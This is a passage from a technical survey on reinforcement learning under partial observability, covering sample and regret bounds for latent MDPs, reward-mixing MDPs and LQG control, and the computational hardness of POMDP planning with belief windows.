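A patient's genes can determine how well a drug works, and they do not change during treatment. *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs* (Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that moves around a city without weather sensors, although the day's weather affects the road surface. In both cases the agent may see everything that changes during the episode, but it does not know one fact that stays the same.

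In a latent Markov decision process (latent MDP), the environment draws one of M types at random at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the episode ends. All types share S states and A actions, but each has its own transition and reward probabilities. The agent sees the state and the reward at every step but never the type. S is therefore the number of visible states, and the equivalent POMDP has SM latent states, one for each combination of state and type. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) describes a variant, the hidden-parameter MDP, in which a hidden parameter replaces the type.

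The belief assigns a probability to each type. Bayes' rule updates these probabilities after each new state and reward, with no transition step because the type stays fixed during an episode.

### Why the revealing condition may fail

The m-step revealing condition requires the next m observations to distinguish all mixtures of latent states. In a latent MDP, this condition can fail harmlessly, as in the building with two identical wings. For example, all types of patient look the same after death. The failure is more serious when two types can be told apart only after a long and particular sequence of actions. The condition then holds only for a large m, if at all, and OMLE's guarantee weakens as m grows because it contains the factor A^m.

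OMLE also requires prior knowledge that short runs of random actions will be informative. Kwon, Mannor and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* that the definition of a latent MDP does not ensure this.

### Comparing outcomes within an episode

Suppose patients have repeated attacks of an illness, and a drug stops each attack with probability 0.8 in one type of patient and 0.2 in the other. If the types are equally common, the drug stops half of all first attacks. A drug that stopped half the attacks in every patient would give the same figure, so a clinic that treats one attack per patient can't tell the two situations apart.

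Two attacks in the same patient can show whether there are two types of patient or all patients are alike. With two types, the outcomes agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, compared with 0.5 if all patients are alike. Among 100 patients, the clinic would expect 68 agreements instead of 50, and chance typically shifts that count by only about 5.

The difference affects the best treatment. Suppose a second drug works 55% of the time in everyone. Using it for two attacks gives 1.10 successes on average. Starting with the first drug and switching only if it fails gives

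0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.115.

A learner that knew only the average success rates would never choose the first drug.

With more types, pairs of outcomes can also be uninformative. For example, suppose there are three drugs and four equally common types. One type responds to no drug, and each of the others responds to a different pair. The results of any two drugs look like independent coin flips, but the number of drugs that work is always even. As in the three-bit lock, the learner has to examine all three results together.

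### A lower bound that is exponential in the number of types

Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, prove that some latent MDPs require on the order of

(SA/M)^M ÷ ε² episodes.

Their construction has a secret sequence of M actions. In a clinical version with three equally common types, each patient either stays in treatment or drops out for good:

| Type | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
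|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays after the right action | Stays after the right action | Reward after the right action |
| 2 | Always stays | Stays after a wrong action | No reward |
| 3 | Stays after a wrong action | Stays after the right action | No reward |

Type 3 drops out if the first action is right, and type 1 drops out if it is wrong. Either way, the learner sees a third of its patients drop out. At step 2, exactly one of the two remaining types drops out, whatever the action. The dropout rates therefore give no information about the secret sequence. A learner sees a reward only if it takes the right action at all three steps and the patient is type 1, which is the case in a third of episodes.

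The same pattern works for any M and gives A^M sequences to search. To make the bound depend on S, Kwon and colleagues replace each choice with a walk through a tree of about S/M states, so the agent effectively chooses among SA/M actions. Making the final reward a slightly biased coin flip adds the factor 1/ε², as in the combination lock.

With 30 states, four actions and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 6.4 million episodes for three types and 6.4 billion for six. Unlike the bound for general POMDPs, this bound does not grow exponentially with H when M is fixed.

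When every type has deterministic transitions and rewards, the bound is nearly exact. Kwon and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the best policy within about H(SA)^M episodes, times a polynomial in M. It repeats each action sequence on the order of M log M times, which is enough to encounter every type. If the same action in the same state produces two different results, each result rules out at least one type. This can happen at most M − 1 times in an episode, which limits how many distinct situations the learner has to explore.

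### Types that the learner can identify

If the learner finds out the type after each episode, the exponential dependence on M disappears. In the example with three types and four actions, every failure with a type 1 patient would expose a wrong action, so nine such failures would be enough to find the sequence. For the general case, the 2021 paper by Kwon and colleagues gives an algorithm that keeps separate counts for each type and adds bonuses for rarely tried actions. Its regret is at most of order

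HS√(MAHK),

up to logarithms, compared with what its planner could achieve if it knew the model.

Without this feedback, the algorithm can estimate the type from its current model, but that model must already be fairly good. In simulations with seven types, the algorithm did as well as with revealed types when it started from a good model, but converged to a worse policy when it started from a poor one. A separate procedure for building the initial model used a million short episodes on problems with three types, and failed when the types were too similar.

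Long episodes can make the type identifiable without feedback. Chen and colleagues call types δ-separated if, for every state and action, the transition probabilities of any two types differ by at least δ in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. After W − 1 transitions, the chance of naming the wrong type is then at most

M × exp(−δ²(W − 1)/2).

For two types with success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, δ is 0.6, and the formula guarantees 99% accuracy after 30 outcomes. Guessing the type from the majority of outcomes reaches that accuracy after 13.

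Earlier methods needed episodes much longer than SA steps, so that the agent could visit every state and action several times. The 2024 paper by Chen and colleagues reduces the requirement to about log(MS/(εδ)) ÷ δ² steps. A version of OMLE then finds an ε-optimal policy within

M²S⁴A²H⁴ ÷ ε² episodes,

up to logarithms, for a total reward of at most 1. It considers only combinations of model and policy in which the first part of the episode almost always identifies the type.

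Chen and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can succeed in polynomially many episodes if H is much smaller than log(M/ε)/δ². They take a hard latent MDP and split each type into many subtypes, which differ in the frequencies of an extra, irrelevant observation. Any two subtypes are δ-separated, so the new problem satisfies the definition. But the extra observation doesn't help the learner, because its distribution over H steps, averaged over a type's subtypes, is almost the same for every type.

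An episode can be too short for efficient learning even if the type can be identified partway through it. Suppose that any N consecutive states and the actions between them determine the type. Chen and colleagues show that episodes of 2N steps are enough for efficient learning, but that with 2N − n steps some problems need on the order of A^(n−1) episodes. In an episode of 2N steps, every action has enough steps either before or after it to show which type of patient it affected, while in shorter episodes some actions in the middle have too few steps on both sides.

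### Types that differ only in their rewards

The drug example belongs to an easier class, in which all types share the same transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues, 2021) solves this class for two equally common types without requiring any separation between them.

Their method uses correlations between rewards. Let x and y be two combinations of state and action, with rewards of 0 or 1, and let d(x) be half the difference between the two types' success rates at x. Then

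P(both succeed) − P(x succeeds) × P(y succeeds) = d(x) d(y).

In the drug example, the probability that both treatments succeed is 0.34, so d² = 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 and d = 0.3. This gives the correct success rates, 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

There are about (SA)² pairs, and the two members of some pairs may never occur in the same episode. The learner can't estimate the correlations for those pairs, but no policy can use them either. The algorithm therefore explores each pair in proportion to how easily a policy can reach it. It needs S²A² episodes times a polynomial in H and 1/ε, and Kwon and colleagues prove a lower bound of order S²A²/ε². With 30 states and four actions, S²A² is 14,400. If the type were visible, the factor would be SA, or 120, for each type.

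The upper bound originally grew as 1/ε⁴ in the worst case, because the proof relied on estimating each type's success rates. *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to 1/ε² by requiring only that the model predict histories correctly. For two equally common types, the upper and lower bounds now have the same dependence on S, A and ε.

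The same paper covers any number M of types. Its algorithm uses correlations among up to 2M − 1 rewards from one episode and needs on the order of (SA)^(2M−1)/ε² episodes, ignoring factors that depend on H and the number of reward values. For two equally common types, the correlations among three rewards follow from those among pairs, so the exponent is 2 instead of 3. The lower bound on the number of episodes has an exponent of order √M.

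If each type's rewards are deterministic, an exponent of order log M is enough. The three-drug example suggests why. Extending its even-number pattern to n deterministic results takes 2^(n−1) types, so M types can hide a pattern among only about log M results. When rewards are random within each type, about n² types can hide a pattern among n results, which is how Kwon and colleagues obtain the exponent √M.

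### Any fixed number of types

When transitions also depend on the type, different policies leave different mixtures of types in each state, so the learner can't simply combine correlations from all its episodes. Kwon and colleagues (2024) gave the first algorithm, LMDP-OMLE, that handles this case for any fixed M with no exponential dependence on H and no separation assumption.

The algorithm keeps every model that fits the data, as OMLE does. It then looks for a policy for which two of these models make different predictions and adds that policy to a list of test policies. It runs combinations of the policies on the list, switching between them at up to 2M − 1 checkpoints per episode and sometimes taking a random action at a checkpoint. It stops when the remaining models make the same predictions for every policy that depends only on the current state and step. Kwon and colleagues prove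 that these models must then make nearly the same predictions for history-based policies too, so the best policy for any of them is close to optimal.

The proof that the algorithm stops uses off-policy evaluation, predicting one policy's results from data collected under another. When states are visible, a model that fits the old data also predicts a new policy's results well, unless that policy reaches some state and action much more often than the old ones did. So if the model's prediction is seriously wrong, the new policy must at least double the highest probability so far of reaching some combination of state, action and step. Each probability can double only a limited number of times before it reaches 1.

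For latent MDPs, the proof considers the probability that the old policies reach a group of up to 2M − 1 state-action pairs in the same episode, given the type. Reaching each pair often enough separately isn't sufficient. The limit is 2M − 1 because two competing models have 2M types between them, and each checkpoint in the argument eliminates at least one type. The learner can't calculate these probabilities because it doesn't know the type, but the algorithm never uses them.

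The table gives the number of episodes for each class, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The middle two rows also omit factors that depend on H and the number of reward values. N is the number of candidate models, and c is a constant.

| Latent MDPs | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Any M types, H > 2M | (M⁴S⁶A⁴H⁷)^(2M−1) × M⁴H² log N ÷ ε² | (SA/M)^M ÷ ε² |
| M types, shared transitions | (SA)^(2M−1) ÷ ε² | (SA)^(c√M) ÷ ε² |
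| Two equally common types, shared transitions | S²A² ÷ ε² | S²A² ÷ ε² |
| Deterministic types | H(SA)^M × a polynomial in M | (SA/M)^M |

In the first row, the exponents in both bounds grow in proportion to M, but those in the upper bound are much larger. For two types, the upper bound contains S¹⁸A¹², even without log N, while the lower bound contains S²A². With 30 states and four actions, the upper bound improves on the A^H of exhaustive search only when episodes are longer than about 150 steps. The result shows that exponential growth in H is avoidable when the number of types is fixed, but the guarantee is too weak for practical use.

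Kwon and colleagues left open whether the exponents can match, and whether regret can grow as √K with a factor of the form (SA)^M. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no improvement on either point, though one may exist.

### A hint about the type

A weak hint at the start of each episode removes the exponential dependence on M. In their 2023 paper on side information, Kwon and colleagues require the hint to distinguish beliefs about the type, much as a γ-observable sensor distinguishes beliefs about the state. For two types, a genetic marker that indicates the correct type 60% of the time meets this requirement with α = 0.2.

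The problem still isn't an ordinary revealing POMDP, where a sensor gives a fresh reading at each step. The hint stays the same throughout the episode, so looking at it again adds no information.

The algorithm first explores with policies that ignore the hint and uses the hints only to fit the model. For these policies, a hint at the start is equivalent to one that arrives after the episode. Compared with the best policy that ignores the hint, a version of OMLE has regret of order

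(M^1.5 H² ÷ α) × √(SAK log N),

up to logarithms. A clinic that used the marker only for research could therefore achieve √K regret by this standard. If the standard is the best policy that also uses the marker to choose treatments, the K^(2/3) lower bound given earlier applies. Exploration that ignores the hint is still enough to find such a policy in polynomially many episodes.

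## Linear systems with noisy sensors

A robot balancing on two wheels can have any tilt and any speed, so it has infinitely many latent states, and bounds that grow with S say nothing about it. If its motion is roughly linear, it can still learn quickly. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control is the standard model of this case. The state x_t is a list of n numbers. At each step the agent receives an output y_t (its observation) and chooses an input u_t (its action):

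x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t and y_t = C x_t + v_t.

A, B and C are fixed matrices, and the disturbance w_t and the sensor noise v_t are independent Gaussian variables. The cost of each step is quadratic in the state and the input, so it grows with the robot's distance from its target and with the force it applies. The system never resets, and T is the number of single steps. Regret is the expected total cost minus that of the best controller that has the model but observes only the same outputs.

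### Estimating and steering with a known model

The belief in this model is always Gaussian, so a mean and a variance describe it completely. The Kalman filter is Bayes' rule for this case. Take a robot on a line, with A = B = C = 1, both noise variances equal to 1, and a cost of x² + u² per step. Let S be the variance of its predicted position just before a reading. The filter moves the prediction a fraction S/(S + 1) of the way towards the reading, which reduces the variance to S/(S + 1). The next disturbance adds 1. In the steady state

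S = S/(S + 1) + 1, so S² = S + 1 and S ≈ 1.618.

The fraction, called the filter gain, is then 0.618. If the robot predicts position 10 and the sensor reads 12, the new estimate is 11.24. If the robot starts from a known position, the prediction variances at the first four readings are 1, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615, so the filter settles almost immediately.

None of these variances depends on the inputs. The agent knows exactly how far each push moves the robot and accounts for it, so the choice of push doesn't affect how certain the position is. The agent therefore has no reason to act just to gain information, as a clinician does when ordering a biopsy. The expected value of x² is the square of the estimate plus the variance, 0.618, which no input can change. The agent can therefore design the filter and the controller separately, and treat the estimate as if it were the true state.

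Here the best input is −0.618 times the estimate. The control gain equals the filter gain because the two solve mirror-image equations. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (Ziemann and Sandberg, 2022) gives these equations for matrices of any size. The average cost is 2.236 per step, compared with 1.618 with a perfect sensor.

### Why small errors cost so little

An agent that doesn't know the model can estimate it and then use the best controller for the estimate as if the estimate were exact. This is certainty-equivalent control. Ziemann and Sandberg write regret in a form that shows what an error costs. For the robot on the line it is

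regret = 2.618 × the sum over all steps of E(u_t − best input)²,

where the best input is the one that an agent with the true model would choose given the same data. A small error in the input therefore costs only its square. A control gain of 0.718 instead of 0.618 raises the average cost by 0.028 per step, and a gain of 0.818 raises it by 0.108, about four times as much.

*Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) proves that a model error of size e makes the controller worse than optimal by order e² per step, with or without sensor noise. The result holds only if e is small enough. In the example, a gain above 2 makes each correction overshoot by more than the original error, so the robot's position diverges. Controllers designed to be robust tolerate larger model errors, but the guarantee for them that Mania and colleagues use as a comparison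 is only of order e.

This changes the arithmetic of exploring first and then committing. N exploratory steps leave a model error of about 1/√N, which now costs 1/N per step instead of 1/√N. Total regret is about

N + T/N,

which is smallest at N = √T. Over a million steps the learner explores for 1,000 and has a regret of about 2,000, leaving out constants. The earlier trade-off, where errors cost 1/√N, gave 18,900.

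*Improper Learning for Non-Stochastic Control* (Simchowitz, Singh and Hazan, 2020) gives the first complete √T regret guarantee for LQG with an unknown model, up to logarithmic factors. The learner applies random inputs for about √T steps and uses least squares to regress each output on the preceding inputs. It then keeps this estimate fixed and adjusts its controller by gradient descent. The basic version assumes that the system is stable without control, but an extension covers unstable systems if the learner starts with a controller that stabilises them.

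### Why there is no combination lock

In a linear system, the effects of inputs add up, so an input u applied i steps ago changes the present output by CA^(i−1)Bu, whatever the agent did before or since. With one input and one output, 20 numbers describe the effect of every possible sequence of 20 inputs. In a combination lock, the effect of an action depends on whether all earlier actions were right, so the learner can only try sequences, and a lock with four actions has about 10¹² sequences of 20 actions.

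Once the learner has estimated these numbers, it can subtract the effect of its own inputs from the outputs. This leaves the output it would have seen if it had done nothing, which Simchowitz and colleagues call "Nature's y". The learner can then add the effect of any other input sequence to find the output that sequence would have produced. It can therefore evaluate every controller from one record, without waiting for an episode in which its actions match the controller's.

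The cost is not a convex function of an ordinary controller's settings, so gradient descent could get stuck in a poor local minimum. Simchowitz and colleagues instead let the input be a weighted sum of recent values of Nature's y. Inputs and outputs are then linear in the weights, so the cost is convex in them and has no poor local minima.

### Learning from the controlled system

The √T rate comes from a learner that stops improving its model after the exploratory phase. If it could keep learning while controlling the system, its model error after t steps would be about 1/√t and its loss per step about 1/t. The losses would add up to about log T, which is about 14 for a million steps.

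However, a controller's inputs respond to earlier disturbances. If a gust pushes the robot right, the controller pushes left, but the robot is still to the right of its target one step later. In a regression of outputs on inputs, pushing left would therefore appear to move the robot right. In the example, the estimated effect of a push would be −0.618 instead of 1.

Lale, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic Regret Bound in Partially Observable Linear Dynamical Systems*, solve this problem by including past outputs in the regression. The Kalman filter's prediction is a weighted sum of past outputs and inputs, and the prediction error is fresh noise, unrelated to any of them. For the robot on the line,

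y_t = (0.618 y_{t−1} + u_{t−1}) + 0.382 (0.618 y_{t−2} + u_{t−2}) + 0.382² (0.618 y_{t−3} + u_{t−3}) + … + new noise.

The weights shrink quickly, so a short window of past data is enough. Their algorithm, AdaptOn, repeats the regression at the start of each epoch and doubles the length of the epochs. Its regret is polylogarithmic, meaning that it is at most a power of log T, even though the system is unknown at first. Simchowitz and colleagues also have a polylogarithmic bound, but only for a known system. (Even then their learner has something to learn, because an adversary may choose the costs and part of the noise.)

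AdaptOn's bound compares the learner with the best controller in a given set. Every controller in the set must be persistently exciting, which means that its inputs vary enough for the regression to work. The bound holds against the true optimum only if the set contains a close approximation to that optimum.

### When the best controller hides what matters

The best controller for the robot on the line obeys the rule

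u_t = 0.146 u_{t−1} − 0.382 y_t.

Each input is an exact combination of two other variables in the regression, so the regression cannot separate the effects of the three, no matter how long the controller runs.

Suppose that in a second system the robot keeps only 69.1% of its displacement from one step to the next (A = 0.691), a push moves it half as far (B = 0.5), and the disturbance has variance 1.32. Under a control gain of 0.618, the expected next position is 0.382 times the present estimate in both systems, since 1 − 0.618 = 0.691 − 0.309. The filter gain and the variance of the prediction errors also agree, so the two systems produce outputs with exactly the same probabilities. But the best gain for the second system is 0.382, and a learner that settles on 0.618 there loses 0.09 per step without ever seeing evidence of its mistake. It can discover the mistake only by choosing pushes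 that appear suboptimal.

Ziemann and Sandberg use this dilemma to prove a lower bound on regret. When data collected under the best controller contain no information about some difference between models, a learner can get that information only by departing from the best inputs. They show that the information gained is at most a constant times the regret R. The squared error in the learner's estimate is therefore at least of order 1/R, and acting on that estimate for T steps adds regret of at least order T/R. So R is at least of order T/R, and hence at least of order √T.

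This bound applies to almost every system whose state is visible and whose A and B are both completely unknown. Ziemann and Sandberg prove it for a special family of systems with noisy sensors. In a small example from this family, two motors of unknown strength push the same part of a machine. The best controller always runs them in the same proportion, so data collected while it runs can be used to estimate only their combined effect in that proportion.

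The machine also has a part that affects the cost but that no sensor measures. AdaptOn's analysis assumes observability, meaning that without noise, n successive outputs would determine the state. The analysis therefore excludes systems like this one, and Ziemann and Sandberg note that their result does not rule out logarithmic regret in the exact setting of Lale and colleagues.

### What determines the rate

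Two papers from late 2026 largely settle which systems allow logarithmic regret. One, *Controller Identifiability* (Zhaobo Liu, September 2026), covers systems with visible states and models close to a known one. Some changes to the model are undetectable while the best controller for the known model runs. If none of these changes alters the best controller to first order, the learner can ignore them and achieve regret of order log T. Otherwise, regret of order √T is unavoidable.

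In November 2026, Liu's *Expected Minimax Regret Rates for Adaptive LQG Control on Fixed Parameter Sets* extended the classification to noisy sensors, with upper and lower bounds that match in T. For two candidate models, let g be roughly the cost per step of using one model's best controller on the other. While the best controller runs, the outputs provide evidence about which model is correct at a rate of d per step. Deviating from that controller at a cost of g per step adds evidence at a rate of about g × b, where b measures how differently the two models respond to inputs.

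Suppose that for the hardest pairs d + gb shrinks like g^r as g becomes small. After T steps the learner still can't separate pairs with T × g^r below 1. It may therefore lose up to g = T^(−1/r) per step, or

T^(1−1/r) in total.

With r = 2 this is √T. With r = 1 the exact rate is log T.

| What the best controller reveals | Example | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but all candidate models have the same best controller | The position doesn't carry over, so the best input is always zero | Bounded |
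| Every difference that matters | Robot on the line, noise variances known | log T |
| Less and less about the motor's strength, which also matters less and less | A motor counteracts a measured force whose effect on the robot may be close to zero | T^(1/3) |
| Nothing about some differences that matter | Robot on the line, noise variances unknown | √T |
| Nothing, and deviating from it doesn't help | An unmeasured quantity affects the cost | T |

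The two rows for the robot on the line come from applying Liu's rule to a small range of systems around it. If the learner knows that the disturbance has variance 1, it can rule out the second system above, and ordinary operation reveals the other nearby alternatives. If it doesn't know the noise variances, d is zero for some pairs and b is of the same order as g, so r = 2.

The earlier results are consistent because the polylogarithmic bound, though correct, uses an easier benchmark than the true optimum. Lale and colleagues assume only upper and lower limits on the noise variances, and a stable version of the robot on the line satisfies their other assumptions about the system. Regret against the true optimum must still grow as √T for this robot, so the optimal controllers cannot all belong to AdaptOn's set.

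Liu proves that when the cost depends only on outputs and inputs, the rate is never worse than √T. If exact numbers specify the range of models and the costs, a finite procedure can also determine the rate before the learner collects any data.

### Systems that are barely observable

Observability is the linear counterpart of the m-step revealing condition. A sensor that measures only position also reveals velocity after two readings, as long as the noise is small compared with the movement. Observability does not measure how well the sensor works. If the robot's sensor transmits only 1% of the position signal (C = 0.01) with the same noise, the prediction variance rises from 1.6 to about 100. If the robot's displacement also grows by 10% per step without control, the variance is about 2,100. Even an agent that knows the model performs worse because of this uncertainty.

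Learning also becomes harder. In the family with two motors, Ziemann and Sandberg's lower bound grows without limit as the sensor that measures the motors' effect weakens. The bound also grows without limit if part of the state becomes both unstable and invisible.

In extreme cases, learning is impossible. In Liu's example of linear regret, a sensor measures a random force z, which moves a hidden part of the machine by θz. The best input cancels part of this movement and so depends on θ. But the outputs depend on neither θ nor the inputs, and the learner doesn't see its costs, so it can't learn θ from any experiment.

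Linearity doesn't remove every exponential factor. Ziemann and Sandberg cite later work by Anastasios Tsiamis, Ziemann and others showing that regret can grow exponentially with quantities that describe a system's structure, even when the state is visible. A √T rate can therefore come with a very large constant for systems that are hard to steer.

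## The memory and computing time a good policy needs

In the linear systems above, the agent chooses an action by multiplying its estimate by a fixed gain. In a general POMDP, computing the best action can take infeasibly long, even for an agent that knows the model and needs no trials. A problem can require few trials but a prohibitive amount of computation, or the reverse.

### Hard problems that need few trials or none

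Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in a known POMDP is PSPACE-complete. A logic puzzle made of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₄ is false, or x₇ is true" shows where the difficulty comes from. At the start of an episode, the environment draws one clause and hides it from the agent. At each step the agent sets the next variable to true or false, without receiving any observations, and at the end it earns 1 if its settings satisfy the drawn clause. The latent state only has to record the clause and whether the agent has satisfied it yet, so 100 clauses need about 200 states. But the agent can be sure of the reward only if its settings satisfy every clause. A planner that finds the best policy therefore determines whether such settings exist, which is the NP-complete satisfiability problem.

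If a coin sets every second variable and the agent sees each result, the agent needs a rule that responds well to every sequence of coin flips, which makes the problem PSPACE-hard. A planner can solve it with little memory by going through the tree of histories one branch at a time and reusing the same memory, but the tree has exponentially many branches.

In this puzzle a flawed rule may fail after only one coin sequence in 2ⁿ, so the puzzle shows hardness only for exponentially small ε. Golowich and colleagues note the same limitation in the 1987 theorem and cite later proofs that cover a constant ε. They also prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that some POMDPs have no near-optimal policy with a reasonably short description. Even finding the best policy that uses only the latest observation is NP-hard.

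Estimating a model can be intractable for a different reason, as in the problem of learning parity with noise. A source emits n random bits, then a final bit that shows whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones. Noise flips the final bit 10% of the time, and the learner must find the subset. The source is a hidden Markov model with four latent states per step, one for each combination of the latest bit and the running parity.

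Without the noise, ordinary linear algebra could find the subset from slightly more than n sequences. With 1,000 bits and 10% noise, about 1,900 sequences contain enough information in principle. But linear algebra needs 1,000 sequences without a flipped bit, and a random choice of 1,000 meets that condition about once in 10⁴⁶ attempts. Faster methods exist, but cryptographers assume that no method runs in polynomial time. Elchanan Mossel and Sébastien Roch showed in 2005 that estimating hidden Markov models in general is at least as hard as this problem.

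Both examples hide the state almost completely. If a noisy sensor showed the running parity at every step, the learner could test separately whether each bit belongs to the subset.

### How beliefs forget where they started

Suppose two clinicians use the medical test from the earlier examples on the same patient, but one starts from a 50% chance of disease and the other from 10%. If four results in a row are positive, the gap between their beliefs goes from 40 percentage points to 42, 11, 1.5 and then 0.2. The gap can grow for a step, but on average new observations bring the beliefs closer together, which is called belief contraction.

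Let b be the correct belief and b′ a belief computed from a wrong starting point. Averaged over the possible observations, Bayes' rule gives

new KL(b, b′) = old KL(b, b′) − KL(Eb, Eb′).

Each observation lowers the divergence between the two beliefs by exactly the divergence between their predictions of that observation. Applying the same transition to both beliefs can't raise it. Under γ-observability, the predictions differ by at least γ times the distance between the beliefs, so by Pinsker's inequality each observation lowers the divergence by at least γ²‖b − b′‖₁²/2. If b′ starts out uniform, the initial divergence is at most log S, so the beliefs can't stay far apart for long.

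This argument alone gives a slow rate. For the medical test, where γ = 0.7, it takes about 280 steps to guarantee a typical distance of 0.1. Golowich and colleagues prove that the distance shrinks exponentially. In their informal statement, the average distance after t steps is at most

S × (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ.

Taken literally, this gives 11 steps for the medical test, and halving the distance again takes two or three more. An agent that remembers only the last L steps, and computes its belief from a uniform start, therefore makes an average error of at most ε if L is of order log(S/ε)/γ⁴. A second proof gives log²(S/ε)/γ², which is better for poor sensors. Ignoring constants, the first formula gives about 30,000 steps for the weak sensor with γ = 0.1, and the second gives about 900. Golowich and colleagues show that the 1/γ² in the second formula cannot be improved.

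### Planning with a window

A window consists of the last L actions and observations. With three possible actions and three possible observations, each added step multiplies the number of possible windows by nine. There are 9⁵ = 59,049 windows of length 5, compared with about 10¹⁹ histories of length 20.

The planner computes an approximate belief for each window, starting from the uniform belief. It then treats the windows as the states of an ordinary decision problem and works backwards from the last step, choosing the action with the highest expected reward in each window. Golowich and colleagues prove that this gives an ε-optimal policy in time

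H × (OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴),

where C is a constant. For fixed γ, this is quasi-polynomial. A typical quasi-polynomial function is n^(log₂ n), which for n = 1,000 is about 10³⁰, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

The formula is too pessimistic for choosing a window in practice. With three states, 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and a sensor with γ = 1/2, it gives a window of about 100 steps, five times the length of the episode, even if C is 1. The theorem reduces computation only in much longer tasks.

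Golowich and colleagues also show that planning can't be much faster, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This is the conjecture that deciding whether a formula with n variables can be satisfied takes time exponential in n. Under it, no planner for all γ-observable POMDPs can run in time

(SAHO)^(o(log(SAHO/ε)/γ)),

where o(…) stands for any exponent that grows more slowly than the expression in brackets.

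The logic puzzle explains the form of this bound. Suppose a sensor reveals the latent state half the time and otherwise returns a blank, so γ = 1/2. If each of 1,024 actions sets ten variables, ten steps set 100 variables. In about one episode in a thousand, every reading is blank, and the agent is then sure of the reward only if its settings satisfy all the clauses. A sufficiently accurate planner must therefore decide whether a formula with 100 variables can be satisfied. There are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, or 1,024¹⁰, which is n^(log₂ n) for n = 1,024. If the sensor reveals the state less often, the length of runs of blanks and the exponent both grow in proportion to 1/γ.

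Golowich and colleagues prove, again under the hypothesis, that planning would take time exponential in some fixed power of the problem's size if the only requirement were that every two states look different.

### Learning without an intractable step

OMLE needs only polynomially many episodes, but its optimistic step searches over all plausible models and all policies. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) avoids this search with an algorithm called BaSeCAMP, which learns the decision problem whose states are windows. To estimate the transition probabilities of this problem, BaSeCAMP must reach every latent state that any policy can reach with reasonable probability, although it never observes these states.

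BaSeCAMP considers the distributions of observations that different policies produce at a given step. It looks for a barycentric spanner, which is a small set of these distributions whose weighted sums, with bounded weights, give all the others. Looking for policies that produce every observation would not work, because a single state may produce all of them.

Suppose three policies lead to groups of patients of whom 10%, 47% and 88% are ill. The first and last form a spanner, since the middle group is a mixture of about 53% of the first and 47% of the last. The first two would be a poor choice, because expressing the last group as a combination of them requires weights of −1.1 and 2.1, which magnify errors.

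Under γ-observability, different mixtures of states give different distributions of observations, so the weights that combine the spanner policies' observation distributions into another policy's also combine their state distributions. If some policy reaches a state with probability p, at least one of the spanner policies (there are at most S) reaches it with probability of order p/S, so playing them all explores every reachable state.

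The algorithm can compute spanners only in its current estimate of the window problem, which is inaccurate at first. It therefore alternates between finding spanner policies and using their data to improve the estimate. It learns a near-optimal policy in quasi-polynomial time, but it also needs quasi-polynomially many episodes, while OMLE needs only polynomially many. A planner that knows the model could simulate the episodes and run a learning algorithm on them, so the lower bound on planning time also applies to learning. This bound doesn't rule out an algorithm with polynomially many episodes and quasi-polynomial time. Cai and colleagues achieve this when the learner sees the true states during training.

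### Two meanings of "decodable"

In an m-step decodable problem, the last m observations and the actions between them determine the state. A policy that remembers only this window therefore loses no useful information, and treating each window as a state gives an exact decision problem with visible states. For any fixed m, standard methods for such problems can plan and learn in polynomial time. With three actions, three observations and m = 3, for example, there are only 243 windows. In 2022, Yonathan Efroni and colleagues gave algorithms for m-step decodable problems that need a number of episodes exponential in m but not in H.

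Even with m = 1, computing time can be an obstacle when there are too many possible observations to list, as with camera images. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) studies a learner that has a set of candidate rules for turning an image into a latent state. The number of episodes depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, not on the number of images. Early algorithms had to try every rule, but later ones call a regression subroutine instead.

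Rohatgi and Foster prove that, under a mild condition, exploring efficiently is as hard as a regression problem in which the learner predicts an outcome from two images and the outcome depends only on their latent states. Under a cryptographic assumption, being able to predict from a single image is not enough to explore efficiently for some sets of rules. It is enough if the learner can return to any observation it has already seen.

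In Dobson and colleagues' definition, a sensor is ρ-decodable as long as the state can be guessed correctly from one observation with probability at least ρ. The corridor of four squares is ρ-decodable with ρ = 1/3, because three of its squares look alike. It can't be γ-observable, because it has more states than observations.

To plan with such a sensor, Dobson and colleagues imagine a coin that comes up heads with probability ρ/2 at each step, and arrange the probabilities so that the guess is always right on heads. The agent doesn't see the coin. If it knew that the last heads came seven steps ago, it could start from the guess made then, apply Bayes' rule to the steps since, and ignore everything earlier. Because it doesn't know, it keeps a probability for each possible time of the last heads. Its belief is a mixture of beliefs that it can compute from recent steps, and only the weights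 of the mixture depend on the more distant past. The recent steps number at most

(2/ρ) × log(4H²/ε), rounded up,

since a longer run of tails is rare enough to neglect. The planner rounds the weights to a fine grid and works backwards from the last step as before.

This works even if beliefs never merge. For example, if a test gives random results and a patient's condition never changes, clinicians who start with beliefs of 50% and 10% will disagree forever, and no one can tell from any window of results which clinician started with which belief. The test is still decodable with ρ = 1/2, by coin toss, and the weights preserve the difference between their beliefs.

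The table compares what the three conditions provide, omitting constants.

| Condition | What the agent remembers | Planning time | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-observable | The last log(SH/ε)/γ⁴ steps | H × (AO)^(log(SH/ε)/γ⁴) | Quasi-polynomial in episodes and time |
| m-step decodable | The last m observations and the actions between them | Polynomial for fixed m | Polynomial for fixed m |
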